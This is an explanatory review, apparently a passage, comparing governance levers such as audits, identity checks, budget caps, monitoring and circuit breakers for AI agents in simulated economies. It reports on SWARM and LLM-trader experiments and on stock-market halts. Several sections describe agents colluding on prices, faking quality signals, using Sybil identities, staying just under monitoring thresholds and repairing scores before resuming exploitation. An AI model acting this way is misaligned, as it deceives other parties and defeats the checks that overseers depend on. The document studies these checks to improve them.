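# Comparing audits, identity checks, budget caps and monitoring as ways to govern AI agents in simulated economies

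## What the levers are and why they are tested in simulated economies

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching, buying or sending messages, without a person approving each one. Most newer agents are LLM agents, in which a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, chooses each action. When many agents trade, work and compete with one another, someone has to decide how to prevent cheating. The candidate methods, such as audits, identity checks, spending limits, surveillance and trading halts, are mostly familiar from human markets.

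Audits, identity checks, budget caps and monitoring are all governance levers, meaning rules or mechanisms outside the agents that change what they can do, what it costs them, or what others know about them. This definition includes fining an agent but not retraining its model. Researchers now test levers in simulated economies, which are software worlds where agents trade, work or compete for resources under fixed rules. The agents in one such world are its agent population. A useful description of a population includes the number and types of agents, the models they run on and the instructions they are given.

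### Harm that no single agent's test reveals

Safety work has mostly tested agents one at a time, which can miss harms that arise when agents interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of a longer report by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a market with two sellers, each using a pricing agent told to make as much profit as it can. One agent raises its price by a dollar. The other could undercut it, but price cuts get matched and leave both sellers with less, so it raises its price by a dollar too. The first agent detects that the rise held and raises its price again. Customers pay more, although neither agent has sent the other a message or disobeyed its owner. A tester who gave either agent a fixed list of rival prices would find a competent pricing tool, because the harm comes from how the agents react to each other.

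Something similar has already happened with simpler software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the full report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the same department, cites a study of German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins in local markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no channel for communicating with each other.

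### Where the proposals come from

Much of the current list of levers appears in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a patchwork of specialised agents that hire and sell to one another, whereas most safety methods assume a single powerful model that one developer can test before release. So they propose to govern the market where the agents meet, in four layers: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent that enters, live monitoring with human overseers, and outside regulation such as liability and insurance. Market design includes circuit breakers, identities tied to a legal owner, reputation systems, deposits that a misbehaving agent forfeits, and tamper-proof logs.

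Tomašev and colleagues expect no single measure to be enough. Their case for combining many measures depends on those measures mostly failing for unrelated reasons, which is not safe to assume. For example, if an agent can get a new identity for free, its bad reputation, its ban and its record of past fines all disappear at once.

Reid and colleagues cover many of the same mechanisms and ask who can apply each one. Where a single organisation runs every agent, it can inspect, limit or stop any of them. Where several organisations send agents into a shared marketplace under agreed rules, each can see only its own agents, so the marketplace has to handle tasks such as keeping shared logs and halting all trading. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to impose a rule on everyone, and an organisation can do little more than restrict its own agents and distrust the rest. A spending limit,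 for example, is a routine setting inside a company and a condition of membership in a marketplace, but nobody can enforce one across the open internet.

Neither group measured how much any lever helps. Tomašev and colleagues call on researchers to prototype and evaluate different market designs, starting with narrow and controllable uses.

### The five levers

| Lever | What the operator looks at | When it acts | What it does to the agent | Who can operate it |
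|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | A sample of past actions or reports | After the act | Penalises the violations found | A platform or public authority; an owner, for its own agents |
| Identity check | Proof of who stands behind an account, or its payment history | At entry, sometimes again later | Admits or refuses the account, and links its conduct to one party | A platform; a public authority that issues credentials |
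| Budget cap | A running total of money, computing or actions | Before the action that would exceed the limit | Blocks that action | An owner or a platform |
| Monitoring | Messages, trades and tool use as they happen | Continuously | Nothing by itself; it may set off another lever | An owner, for its own agents; a platform, for the whole population; a public authority with access to the data |
| Circuit breaker | One measured quantity and its threshold | When the quantity crosses the threshold | Suspends the agent or the market | An owner, for its own agents; a platform or public authority, for a market |

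Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, distinguish monitoring from audits by timing and depth, though people often treat the two as the same. Monitoring is ongoing observation that reveals warning signs, and an audit is a later, closer examination that can establish what happened. They want warning signs to trigger some audits and others to happen at random, because an agent that can predict when it will be examined can behave well only at those times.

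Identity checks matter mainly because other levers depend on them. A fine, a ban or a bad reputation works only if the account that returns tomorrow belongs to the same party as today's. The standard way to evade identity checks is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent accounts, often to fake a reputation. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent an unforgeable cryptographic identifier, bound to its owner's verified legal identity, before the agent may trade. The same requirement would apply to agents created by other agents. This still leaves open when a modified agent counts as a new one. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer whose "Model A" is under sanction can change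 1% of its parameters and release "Model A.1", and no accepted standard determines whether that is a new agent.

A budget cap is the simplest of the five levers because nobody has to judge whether a purchase is harmful, only whether it fits under the limit. The difficulty is where to enforce it. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent authorized to spend $20,000. Its owner notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. But the agent read its limit only once, on the first day, and it closes the deal for more than $10,000. A cap works only if a system outside the agent checks the current limit at the point of payment for every transaction.

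The first obstacle to monitoring is speed. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) observes that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible and guardrails have to be in place beforehand. Automated monitoring with a fixed threshold can be evaded, because an agent that learns the threshold can stay just below it, for instance by spreading a burst of trades over a longer period. The paper therefore calls for trigger conditions that change and stay hidden from the agents.

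Circuit breakers come from stock exchanges, where they are meant to interrupt chain reactions such as the Flash Crash of 2010, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American shares and to which automated trading contributed. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes a graduated version. The mildest response raises transaction costs or slows down particular fast-moving agents, and the most severe pauses all non-essential activity. Trading resumes fully only after someone has worked out what the anomaly was. An owner can fit a small breaker to its own agent, but no operator can single-handedly halt a cascade that runs across several platforms.

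### Prevention and deterrence

Some levers prevent offences by blocking a forbidden action before it takes effect, as a budget cap does when it refuses a payment over the limit. Others, such as audits, deter offences by punishing completed actions so that such actions become unprofitable. An identity check does some of each, because it keeps unverified accounts out and makes it harder for verified ones to escape later punishment. A circuit breaker usually limits the spread of harm already under way, so it fits neither category well. Reid and colleagues class this as recovery.

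Prevention does not depend on what the agent wants, but it requires someone to recognise each forbidden action on its own and in advance. In the two-seller market there is nothing to refuse, because no single price rise breaks a rule. Deterrence can address conduct that is visible only as a pattern, and an inspector needs to check only a sample of it. However, deterrence works only if the prospect of punishment changes what the agent does.

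The condition for that comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary economic choice: a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In its simplest form, with the offender comparing average gains and losses, an offence stops paying when

p × F > g

where p is the probability of detection, F the penalty and g the gain from the offence. Suppose an agent gains 20 by misreporting the quality of its goods, the platform audits a quarter of all reports and always recognises a false one, and the penalty is 100. The expected penalty is 0.25 × 100 = 25, which is more than 20. Over four false reports the agent gains 80 and, on average, pays one penalty of 100, so it ends up 20 worse off than if it had been honest. The break-even audit probability is 0.2. If the platform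 cuts its audits to one report in ten, the expected penalty falls to 10 and lying pays again.

The platform could fix that by raising the penalty above 200. On the formula alone, rare audits with very large fines are the less expensive deterrent, because audits cost money and announcing a fine costs little, but large fines may deter less than the formula implies. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of punishment affects offending more than its size does. A software agent can also lose only what it has. If the account in the example holds 50 and its owner can abandon it, the expected penalty is 0.25 × 50 = 12.5, and the offence stays profitable however large the stated fine is. Tomašev and colleagues propose deposits to address this problem. An agent would place a bond in escrow before taking on high-stakes work, and would lose it if an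 independent overseer (itself an AI system in their design) confirmed malicious or negligent conduct.

All of this assumes an agent that responds to incentives, and some plainly do. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment with pricing programs that learn by trial and error, in which the designers subtracted a penalty from a program's reward whenever its price rose above the market average. Collusion dropped sharply as the penalty grew, and came close to zero for large penalties. Such programs adjust their behaviour according to their reward, so the penalty influences them directly.

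LLM agents are harder to predict because a fine reaches them as text. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models that chose between truthful and distorted reports under audit rules that made one or the other more profitable. When each option was labelled with its expected payoff, the models overwhelmingly picked the more profitable one. When they had only a description of the audit rule and had to work out the payoffs themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it was more profitable. This complicates the advice to keep triggers hidden, because secrecy makes a threshold harder to game but an agent cannot be expected to weigh odds it does not know.

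Incentives may also be the wrong explanation for some models' behaviour. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) sets Becker's account beside two rival explanations from the study of human behaviour: that people obey because they regard an authority as legitimate, and that they follow social norms. On Becker's account, the wording of a rule should make no difference. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending.

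Reid and colleagues go further and state that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents, whose identities are transient. This seems right about the agents themselves but too strong as a claim about deterrence, because most agents have an owner with money to lose. If an identity check links an agent to its owner, the penalty can fall on someone who does respond to it.

### What a simulation offers

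If a real platform introduces audits in March and fraud falls in April, nobody can rerun April without the audits to check whether they caused the drop. In a simulation, the experimenter can run the same economy with and without the lever, and can fix the seed, the number that determines the random draws, so that both versions get the same draws. Changing one setting while holding the others fixed is called an ablation. With LLM agents, a single pair of runs proves little because, as Reid and colleagues note, the same starting state can lead to different outcomes. Only repeated runs can separate the effect of a lever from chance.

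Simulated economies also provide complete records, because an experimenter can log every message and trade. Regulators know only about the frauds that somebody caught, but an experimenter who builds cheating into the design can also count the frauds that went undetected. This gives a true detection rate to use in Becker's formula.

Simulation also lets an experimenter switch off every safeguard, add an agent that steals, or let a shared resource collapse without hurting anyone. In GovSim, a simulation that Reid and colleagues cite, language models drew on renewable resources such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, they usually exhausted them quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Idowu and colleagues accordingly put simulation before small real-world pilots in a staged release. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which presents the results of a 2026 workshop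 with the Brookings Institution, likewise recommends test environments for conflict and collusion between agents.

Experimenters need scores to compare levers. Welfare is the total benefit counted in a simulation, usually the sum of the agents' payoffs. Toxicity, a score from the SWARM group of simulations, is the average estimated probability that an accepted interaction is harmful. Collusion occurs when agents that should compete coordinate at the expense of others.

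This control makes the simulations less realistic. Reid and colleagues see a wide gap between the simplified worlds that researchers can feasibly run and the conditions agents meet in use, where other agents adapt and the environment changes. The experimenter also chooses the population of agents, and that choice can determine the result before the first run. Many simulations use scripted agents, which follow a fixed program and respond to a rule change only if the program includes a response. If it doesn't, an audit that satisfies Becker's condition by a wide margin can drain the agent's account or drive it out of the market, but cannot deter it from cheating.

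## Circuit breakers, taxes, random audits and reputation rules in one scripted economy

SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) is an open-source simulator in which mostly scripted agents interact under rules that the experimenter can tighten or loosen one at a time. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) uses it to vary a circuit breaker, a transaction tax, random audits and reputation decay in the same population of seven agents. Because the agents and the scoring stay the same, the benefits and drawbacks of the four measures can be compared directly. The agents are scripted to respond very little to penalties, so the results show what each measure achieves when deterrence is nearly impossible.

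A run lasts 20 epochs of 15 steps each. At each step an agent proposes an interaction to another agent, which accepts or rejects it. Every interaction is either beneficial or harmful, but a platform could not observe which, so SWARM estimates it from data a platform could record.

### From signals to a toxicity score

SWARM records five signals. Task progress and the change in the other party's engagement each run from −1 to +1. The other three are counts: rounds of rework, rejections by a verifier, and misuses of a tool. SWARM turns each count into a score that starts at 1 when nothing went wrong and falls towards −1 as the count grows. For n rounds of rework the score is 2 × 0.3ⁿ − 1, so a single round takes it from 1 to −0.4. Rejections and tool misuses follow the same formula with 0.4 and 0.5 in place of 0.3, and their average is the verifier score. A weighted sum then gives the proxy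 score v:

v = 0.4 × progress + 0.2 × rework score + 0.2 × verifier score + 0.2 × engagement

Progress has double weight because it is the only direct measure of the outcome.

Take an interaction with progress of 0.5, no rework, one rejection, no tool misuse and a slight rise in engagement of 0.1. The rejection lowers the verifier score to 0.4. The sum is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.02, so v = 0.5. SWARM converts this into p, the estimated probability that the interaction was beneficial:

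p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73

The 2 in the exponent determines how quickly p moves away from one half as evidence accumulates. It also keeps p between 0.12 and 0.88, so an interaction with a perfect score on every signal still counts as 12% likely to be harmful. Aiersilan and Savitt concede that nobody has calibrated this conversion against human judgements.

The payoffs are averages over the two possible outcomes. In the "strict" scenario, which is the starting point for the lever experiments, a beneficial interaction creates 2.5 units for the two agents, a harmful one costs them 1.5, and a harmful one also does 3 units of damage to others. For the example:

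expected surplus = 0.73 × 2.5 − 0.27 × 1.5 ≈ 1.42

expected harm = 0.27 × 3 ≈ 0.81

The two agents split the surplus equally, so each gets 0.71. SWARM then subtracts each agent's governance costs and adds a bonus proportional to its reputation. It can also charge the agents for a share of the expected harm, but the strict scenario does not, so the 0.81 of expected harm does not reduce their payoffs. One agent may also pay the other, but this payment cancels out when SWARM adds up the payoffs to get welfare.

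Toxicity is the mean of 1 − p over all accepted interactions. The example contributes 0.27. *SWARM*, the project's web page, treats a toxicity above 0.3 as a sign of "serious problems", and most of the results below are within a few hundredths of that threshold.

### The agents and the levers

The strict scenario has seven agents: three honest, two opportunistic, one deceptive and one adversarial. The honest agents' progress is about 0.8, with almost no rework or rejections. The opportunistic agents minimise effort. Their progress averages 0.4 but varies widely, and they need about one round of rework per interaction. The adversarial agent tries to do as much harm as it can, and its progress is negative.

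The deceptive agent makes almost no progress but keeps rework low and engagement high. Suppose it also avoids every rejection and gets full marks for engagement. Its v is then 0.6 and its p is 0.77, higher than in the example above, where half the work got done. Any lever that acts on toxicity will therefore tend to miss this agent. (The description of the agent in Savitt (2026), in *SWARM*, the page for the software package, is somewhat different: it behaves honestly until others trust it and then exploits them.)

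Three of the four levers act on payoffs. The tax takes a percentage from each interaction. Each interaction also has a fixed probability of being audited, and an audit can lead to a penalty. Reputation decay multiplies every agent's reputation by a constant at the end of each epoch, so that agents cannot keep relying on past good conduct. In the strict scenario the constant is 0.85, so an agent that earns no new reputation loses half its reputation in a little over four epochs.

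The circuit breaker suspends an agent for a set number of epochs once its running toxicity passes a threshold or it accumulates too many violations. A suspended agent cannot trade, even if its script calls for it. SWARM also offers deposits, a collusion detector and charges for harm, but the experiments below do not test them.

### What each lever cost and what it bought

The strict scenario sets the circuit breaker at 0.35, the tax at 10%, audits at 25% of interactions and reputation decay at 0.85. With all four in place, welfare averaged 108.5 and toxicity 0.300. Aiersilan and Savitt then varied one parameter at a time and ran each setting with the same five seeds. The table compares the loosest setting of each parameter with the strict one.

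| Lever | From loosest to strict setting | Change in welfare | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 | −38.5 (−26%) | −0.027 |
| Transaction tax | From 0 to 10% | −27.7 (−20%) | +0.006 |
| Reputation decay | From none to 15% per epoch | −9.2 (−8%) | +0.007 |
| Random audits | From none to 25% of interactions | −3.4 (−3%) | +0.001 |

At the strict setting, the standard deviation between seeds was about 12 for welfare and 0.011 for toxicity. The effects of audits and decay are smaller than these deviations, so five runs cannot establish them with any confidence. Comparing the two settings seed by seed might establish them, but Aiersilan and Savitt report only averages and spreads.

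Only the breaker lowered toxicity, and it did so by removing agents. An opportunist with progress of 0.4, one round of rework and otherwise neutral signals has a 1 − p of 0.36, just over the strict threshold of 0.35. A breaker set there would therefore suspend such agents some of the time, while one set at 0.50 would rarely suspend them. These suspensions probably also explain the welfare loss, because each blocked interaction of this kind would have created an expected surplus of about 1.05 for the two agents involved. It would also have caused expected harm of about 1.09 to others, so the lost trade would be worth roughly nothing if outsiders were counted.

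Tightening the breaker further, to a threshold of 0.20, reduced welfare to 38 and raised toxicity to 0.335, about the same as with the breaker at its loosest. Aiersilan and Savitt say very low thresholds improve toxicity minimally, but their figures show no improvement at 0.20. The likely reason is that honest agents also exceed this threshold, since their average p of 0.742 means an average toxicity of about 0.26, and a breaker that suspends nearly everyone does not select for good conduct. Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 gave identical results, so moving the threshold between those two values never changed whom the breaker suspended.

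A threshold of 0.35 was therefore the best of the five tested, for this population and this way of scoring. The neighbouring settings, 0.20 and 0.50, both had clearly higher toxicity, so the useful range may be narrow. An operator who did not already know how honest agents score would have trouble finding it.

A 30% tax lowered welfare by 64 points compared with no tax and raised toxicity by 0.02, an increase nearly three quarters as large as the reduction from the circuit breaker. Some of the welfare loss occurs because the payoff formulas subtract the tax without returning the revenue to anyone, whereas a real platform would spend it. In a supplementary run, a 15% tax lowered welfare from 165 to 140, almost exactly the drop expected if everyone paid 15% and nothing else changed. In the main experiment, welfare fell by a larger percentage than the tax rate, which fits Aiersilan and Savitt's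 view that the tax also discouraged trade.

The economy did best without reputation decay, with welfare at 118 and toxicity at 0.292. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that decay demotivates cooperative agents who rely on the trust they have built up. A simpler explanation for scripted agents is that reputation is a term in the payoff formula, with a weight of 1.5 in this scenario, so shrinking everyone's reputation lowers welfare even if no agent changes its behavior.

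### Why the audits changed nothing

Randomly auditing half of all interactions in SWARM did not lower toxicity, which was 0.2998 with those audits and 0.2985 with none. The project's package page lists "deter hidden exploitation" as the purpose of random audits.

Aiersilan and Savitt offer two possible explanations. One is that deterrence had already reached its limit at low audit rates. If so, toxicity should have dropped visibly between no audits and a 5% audit rate, but it did not change. The other is that the penalties were too small to change behaviour. In Becker's terms, the expected fine (p × F) might have been less than the gain from a violation (g). That could explain the result if agents compared the two, but an opportunist in SWARM draws its progress from a fixed distribution and behaves the same however often it is fined. Larger fines would only have lowered welfare faster, unless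 the violations also counted towards a suspension.

The paper's limitations section is more accurate, acknowledging that the mostly rule-based agents treat taxes, freezes and audits as "mere accounting penalties" and cannot adjust their policies in response. When the experimenters instead charged agents for a growing share of the harm they caused, toxicity stayed at 0.3150 in every setting. The audit result therefore provides very little evidence about audits, since it would have been much the same with any fine and any detection rate.

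A companion experiment, built with the general agent-based modelling toolkit Mesa, replaced some of the fixed behaviour. It charged agents for the full expected harm and let the threshold for accepting an interaction adapt. Aiersilan and Savitt also describe agents that learned to improve their quality after a rejection. Toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher than with a fixed threshold, a far larger effect than any lever had in the main experiment.

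The experiment is limited evidence about the four levers, mainly because it did not vary audits, taxes or the breaker. It shows that results from fixed scripts can reverse once agents respond. This is a reason to distrust the zero result for audits, but the experiment doesn't provide a better estimate. Part of the fall in toxicity may also be due to selection. Toxicity is measured only on accepted interactions, so a stricter acceptance rule lowers the average even if nobody behaves better.

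Aiersilan and Savitt also ran SWARM with LLM agents and conclude that its governance layer transfers to them without modification. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made 305 proposals, eight times as many as scripted agents, and earned nearly the same payoffs (0.544 against 0.551). Two Claude 3.5 models kept to their safety training under hostile instructions, and none of 19 statistical comparisons across 54 episodes showed a significant difference. GPT-4o Mini, in a market with deceptive traders, rejected about 73 of 80 offers. All of these models date from 2024. None of the reported results compares one lever setting with another, so they don't show whether an LLM agent would behave better under a 25% audit rate. They support the narrower claim that SWARM can score what LLM agents do.

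### The claim that strict governance costs 40% of welfare

The paper's most prominent result comes from a different comparison, between the strict scenario and a "baseline" with no tax, breaker, audits or decay. Toxicity was 0.300 in both, but welfare was 40.2% lower under strict governance (108.5, against 181.4 in the baseline). Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that the rules extracted value without materially improving safety.

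The two scenarios differ in their agents and payoffs as well as their rules. The baseline has five agents, three of them honest, one opportunistic and one deceptive. The strict scenario adds another opportunist and an adversary, which lowers the honest share from 60% to 43%. Under the baseline payoffs, a beneficial interaction creates 2 units, a harmful one takes 1 unit from the agents and does 2 units of damage to others, and reputation counts for less than in the strict scenario. Before any rule applies, the example interaction with v = 0.5 yields a surplus of 1.19 in the baseline and 1.42 in the strict scenario. So the 40% combines the effects of the rules, the two extra agents and the different payoff scale, some of which push in opposite directions.

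A difference between the populations also changes what equal toxicity implies. If a population with an added adversary ends up no more toxic than one without, the rules may well have had an effect.

The paper doesn't test the strict population with every lever off, which would be the cleanest comparison, but its one-lever experiments allow a rough estimate. If the four effects in the table simply added up, the ungoverned strict population would have had welfare of about 187 and toxicity of about 0.312. Strict governance would then have reduced welfare by 42% and toxicity by about 0.012. The effects may not add up, because each was measured with the other three levers on, and a breaker that has already suspended the worst agents leaves fewer violations for audits to find. Still, the estimate suggests that the headline figure for welfare may be about right, partly by luck, and that the levers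 were badly combined, with the tax and the decay undoing about half of what the breaker achieved. An operator of this economy who wanted lower toxicity would do better to keep the breaker and drop the rest.

### Agents that stay just inside the threshold

Some of SWARM's scripted agents, which Aiersilan and Savitt call threshold dancers, try to stay just inside the freeze threshold. One of their seven scenarios puts three threshold dancers in a market with two honest agents and three cautious agents that treat others as they have been treated. Welfare reached 354.8, the highest of the seven, but toxicity was 0.353 and every run failed the paper's safety criteria.

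The details of this scenario are inconsistent. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute the result to agents operating just below a freeze threshold of about 0.35, but they had set this scenario's breaker at 0.80. Their appendix has these agents aim for a p slightly above the threshold, although the breaker acts on toxicity, which is 1 − p. A p of 0.80 would mean a toxicity of 0.20, which is lower than the average honest agent's. The run shows that a very loose breaker allows mediocre conduct, but it is weak evidence that agents hover just below the threshold.

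The reasoning behind the worry is stronger than the evidence from the run. According to the project's web page, the breaker acts on recent toxicity over a sliding window. Suppose the window covers ten interactions and the threshold is 0.35. An agent that behaves like an average honest agent nine times (0.26 each) and then does the most harm the scale allows (0.88) averages 0.32, so it can repeat this indefinitely without being suspended. A second act that harmful in the same window would raise the average to 0.38 and trip the breaker, so the rule limits the agent to one serious offence in every ten interactions.

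Another of SWARM's scripts, the adaptive adversary, responds to a suspension by doing good work just long enough to repair its score, then goes back to exploiting others. It is one of the few scripts that react to a lever at all, but it reacts to the rule's timing, and its aims stay the same.

Aiersilan and Savitt recommend continuous scores, with a response that grows with the measured risk. Their best evidence comes from a simulated agent that kept optimising its own costs, cutting them by 98% over 579 interactions. Its quality declined, but it still passed every pass-or-fail test. The trend in toxicity and the variation in quality both revealed the problem. A graduated response would also remove the large reward for stopping just short of a single threshold. It would do less about agents that fake the signals themselves, since inflated engagement would also distort a continuous score.

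### Trading halts on stock exchanges

Hovering makes sense for an agent that wants to stay in the market and could be suspended individually. A market-wide halt creates a different incentive, and stock exchanges have several decades of experience with such halts.

American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that the American breaker went off only once before 2020, in October 1997, and then four times in ten days in March 2020. China introduced a breaker with a 5% threshold in January 2016. It went off on two of its first four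 days, and the authorities soon abolished it.

The main worry about circuit breakers is that traders will rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this happens. Investors who cannot trade during a halt have to hold their shares through any news, so shares become less attractive as a halt approaches. The price must then fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer. In trading data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, volatility and trading volume rose as the market neared a threshold, and volatility rose faster the closer it got. The model predicts this pattern, but some of the turbulence would probably occur without a breaker, because a market near a threshold has usually had bad news.

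Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study on the website of the World Federation of Exchanges, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the four halts of March 2020, and that prices steadied and trading costs fell afterwards. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) similarly concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market and did no harm. The group was evaluating its own members' rule, since it consisted of representatives of the exchanges that operate the breaker and of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading firms.

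The group's timeline also shows that those four days offer little evidence on whether stock traders rush or hold back as the index nears the threshold, because on three of them traders had almost no time to do either. On 9 and 12 March the index crossed the 7% line within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March it did so after one second, before most of the stocks had completed their opening auctions. Futures prices had already hit their own limits overnight. On 18 March the market slid towards the line over about two hours.

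Chinese data are just as divided. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that hit their price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull towards the ceiling became six times as strong when the market index was 3% away from the market-wide breaker. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found the reverse for daily limits on individual shares. Trading cooled as a share approached its limit, and more so when the price was falling. A magnet effect seems to exist in some markets under some rules, so it may or may not appear in a market of AI agents. It requires traders who look ahead to the halt, which SWARM's ordinary scripts don't do, so SWARM's breaker results leave out any rush that such traders might cause.

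There is less disagreement about where to set the threshold, and the advice agrees with what happened in SWARM at a threshold of 0.20. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the 2024 study, told Vereckey that a threshold should depend on how much a market normally moves, and that a tight one is likely to backfire because ordinary news will keep bringing prices near it. China had set a narrower band than the United States, on a more volatile market. Chen also doubts that a breaker should act on the price level alone, and thinks regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, proposes a step in that direction, which is to trigger halts on volatility. In its model, a halt triggered by a price level draws the price towards that level, and this effect is weaker when volatility triggers the halt.

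## Audits, courts and guarantees when the traders can respond

SWARM's scripted agents could not react to a fine, so the experiment left open whether audits deter agents that can. Traders run by language models can read the rules, remember who cheated them and change their strategy. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared seven levers in a marketplace of such traders, including a complaints court, binding contracts and a mediator that guarantees both sides of a trade. Under four of the seven, the traders earned less than they did with no lever.

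### A marketplace of 18 traders

The marketplace has three goods and 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. Six agents produce each good, at a cost of 1 per unit. An agent gains nothing from consuming its own good and 3 from each unit of the other two, so it has to trade. There is no money, so agents swap goods with seven to nine fixed neighbours. A fifth of their goods spoils each round. They can message neighbours privately or broadcast to everyone. Ng and Shen told each agent that it was self-interested and had no obligation to cooperate, and gave it a record of how each past partner had behaved.

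An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it or defect, which means taking the goods and delivering nothing. Defecting earns only a little more than trading honestly. In a one-for-one swap, an honest trader gains 3 and gives up a unit that cost 1 to make, for a net gain of 2. A defector gains 3 and keeps its unit, saving the 1 it cost to make. Defecting therefore earns about 1 extra, once, and may lose the agent a partner with whom every future swap would have been worth 2.

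Ng and Shen ran each condition once, for 200 rounds. They added four "trolls", scripted saboteurs that always defect, at round 51, four more at round 101 and another eight at round 151, when trolls made up nearly half the market. The scores below are the average honest trader's total earnings.

| Lever | Rule | Rounds 1–50 (no trolls) | Rounds 151–200 (16 trolls) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
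| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the swap if both traders hand it over | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | Traders can cut links to defectors and ask for new partners | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Governance | An automatic regulator warns, fines and finally suspends agents that defect often, produce little or rarely trade | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| None (baseline) | Messages and partner records only | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
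| Contracting | Two traders sign terms, and a trader who breaches them pays the other 6 | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a running trust score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints court | A victim pays 1 to file; a guilty defendant pays 5, of which the victim gets 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Any agent can pay 1 to make another agent lose 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

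The baseline did not slide into mutual cheating, contrary to Ng and Shen's starting expectation that self-interested agents will do so unless something stops them. Honest traders earned about 6 per round, and only 11% less in the last fifty rounds than in the first fifty, although almost half the agents were trolls by then. The partner records and the small gain from defecting probably explain this. A lever therefore had little cheating left to remove, while any loss it caused honest traders lowered the score in full.

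With one run per condition, small gaps mean little. Ng and Shen later ran the mediated market six more times with saboteurs driven by a language model, and the totals ranged from 1350 to 1773. Some of that spread comes from differences between the saboteurs, but it is still a reason not to read much into the 79-point gap between governance and the baseline. Sanctions trailed the baseline by 524 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

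Mediation was the only condition in which honest traders earned more in each successive phase. Ng and Shen interpret this as recovery under attack, but the traders might equally have been learning whom to deal with, in which case their earnings would have risen even without trolls. A 200-round run with no trolls would have distinguished the two explanations.

### What the mediator can do

Before trading starts, each agent proposes a rule for the mediator, and then all the agents vote. The rule sets what happens to a swap when both traders hand it to the mediator and when only one does. The mediator can carry out the swap on the proposer's terms, split the difference between two unequal offers, or cancel. If both traders hand over the swap and the rule is to carry it out, the goods change hands simultaneously and neither trader can defect.

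Traders used the mediator for 57.8% of their trades, and Ng and Shen report a defection rate of 0.0% for the rest. Trolls always defect, even when mediation is available, so honest traders must have avoided direct deals with them. A simpler explanation than Ng and Shen's suggestion that the mere availability of mediation deterred cheating is that honest traders dealt directly with partners they already trusted and used the mediator for the others.

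This mediator has powers that would be hard to reproduce outside the simulation. It is part of the simulation's software, so it can move both traders' goods, has access to the exact terms, never makes a mistake and charges nothing. The goods are identical units, so traders cannot dispute their quality. A real escrow service has to take custody of what it exchanges and would charge a fee. If one agent sells another a market analysis, the service can ensure that the file and the payment are exchanged together, but it cannot easily check whether the analysis is good.

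The ranking therefore compares a free and perfect guarantee with punishments that carry fees. Mediation may also have benefited from better advice. Ng and Shen told traders in that condition that delegating was their "strongest tool against defection" and that they should use it with partners who had cheated before. They do not print the instructions for the other levers, so readers can't tell whether those included similar encouragement.

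### Why sanctions came last

Ng and Shen attribute the failure of sanctions to free-riding. Punishing a cheat costs the punisher 1 and benefits everyone who might have met that cheat later, so each trader prefers to leave it to others. This would explain why sanctions did not help, but not why they did so much harm. An unused sanction costs nothing and should leave the market looking like the baseline, yet traders earned 41% less than in the baseline during the first fifty rounds, before any troll had arrived.

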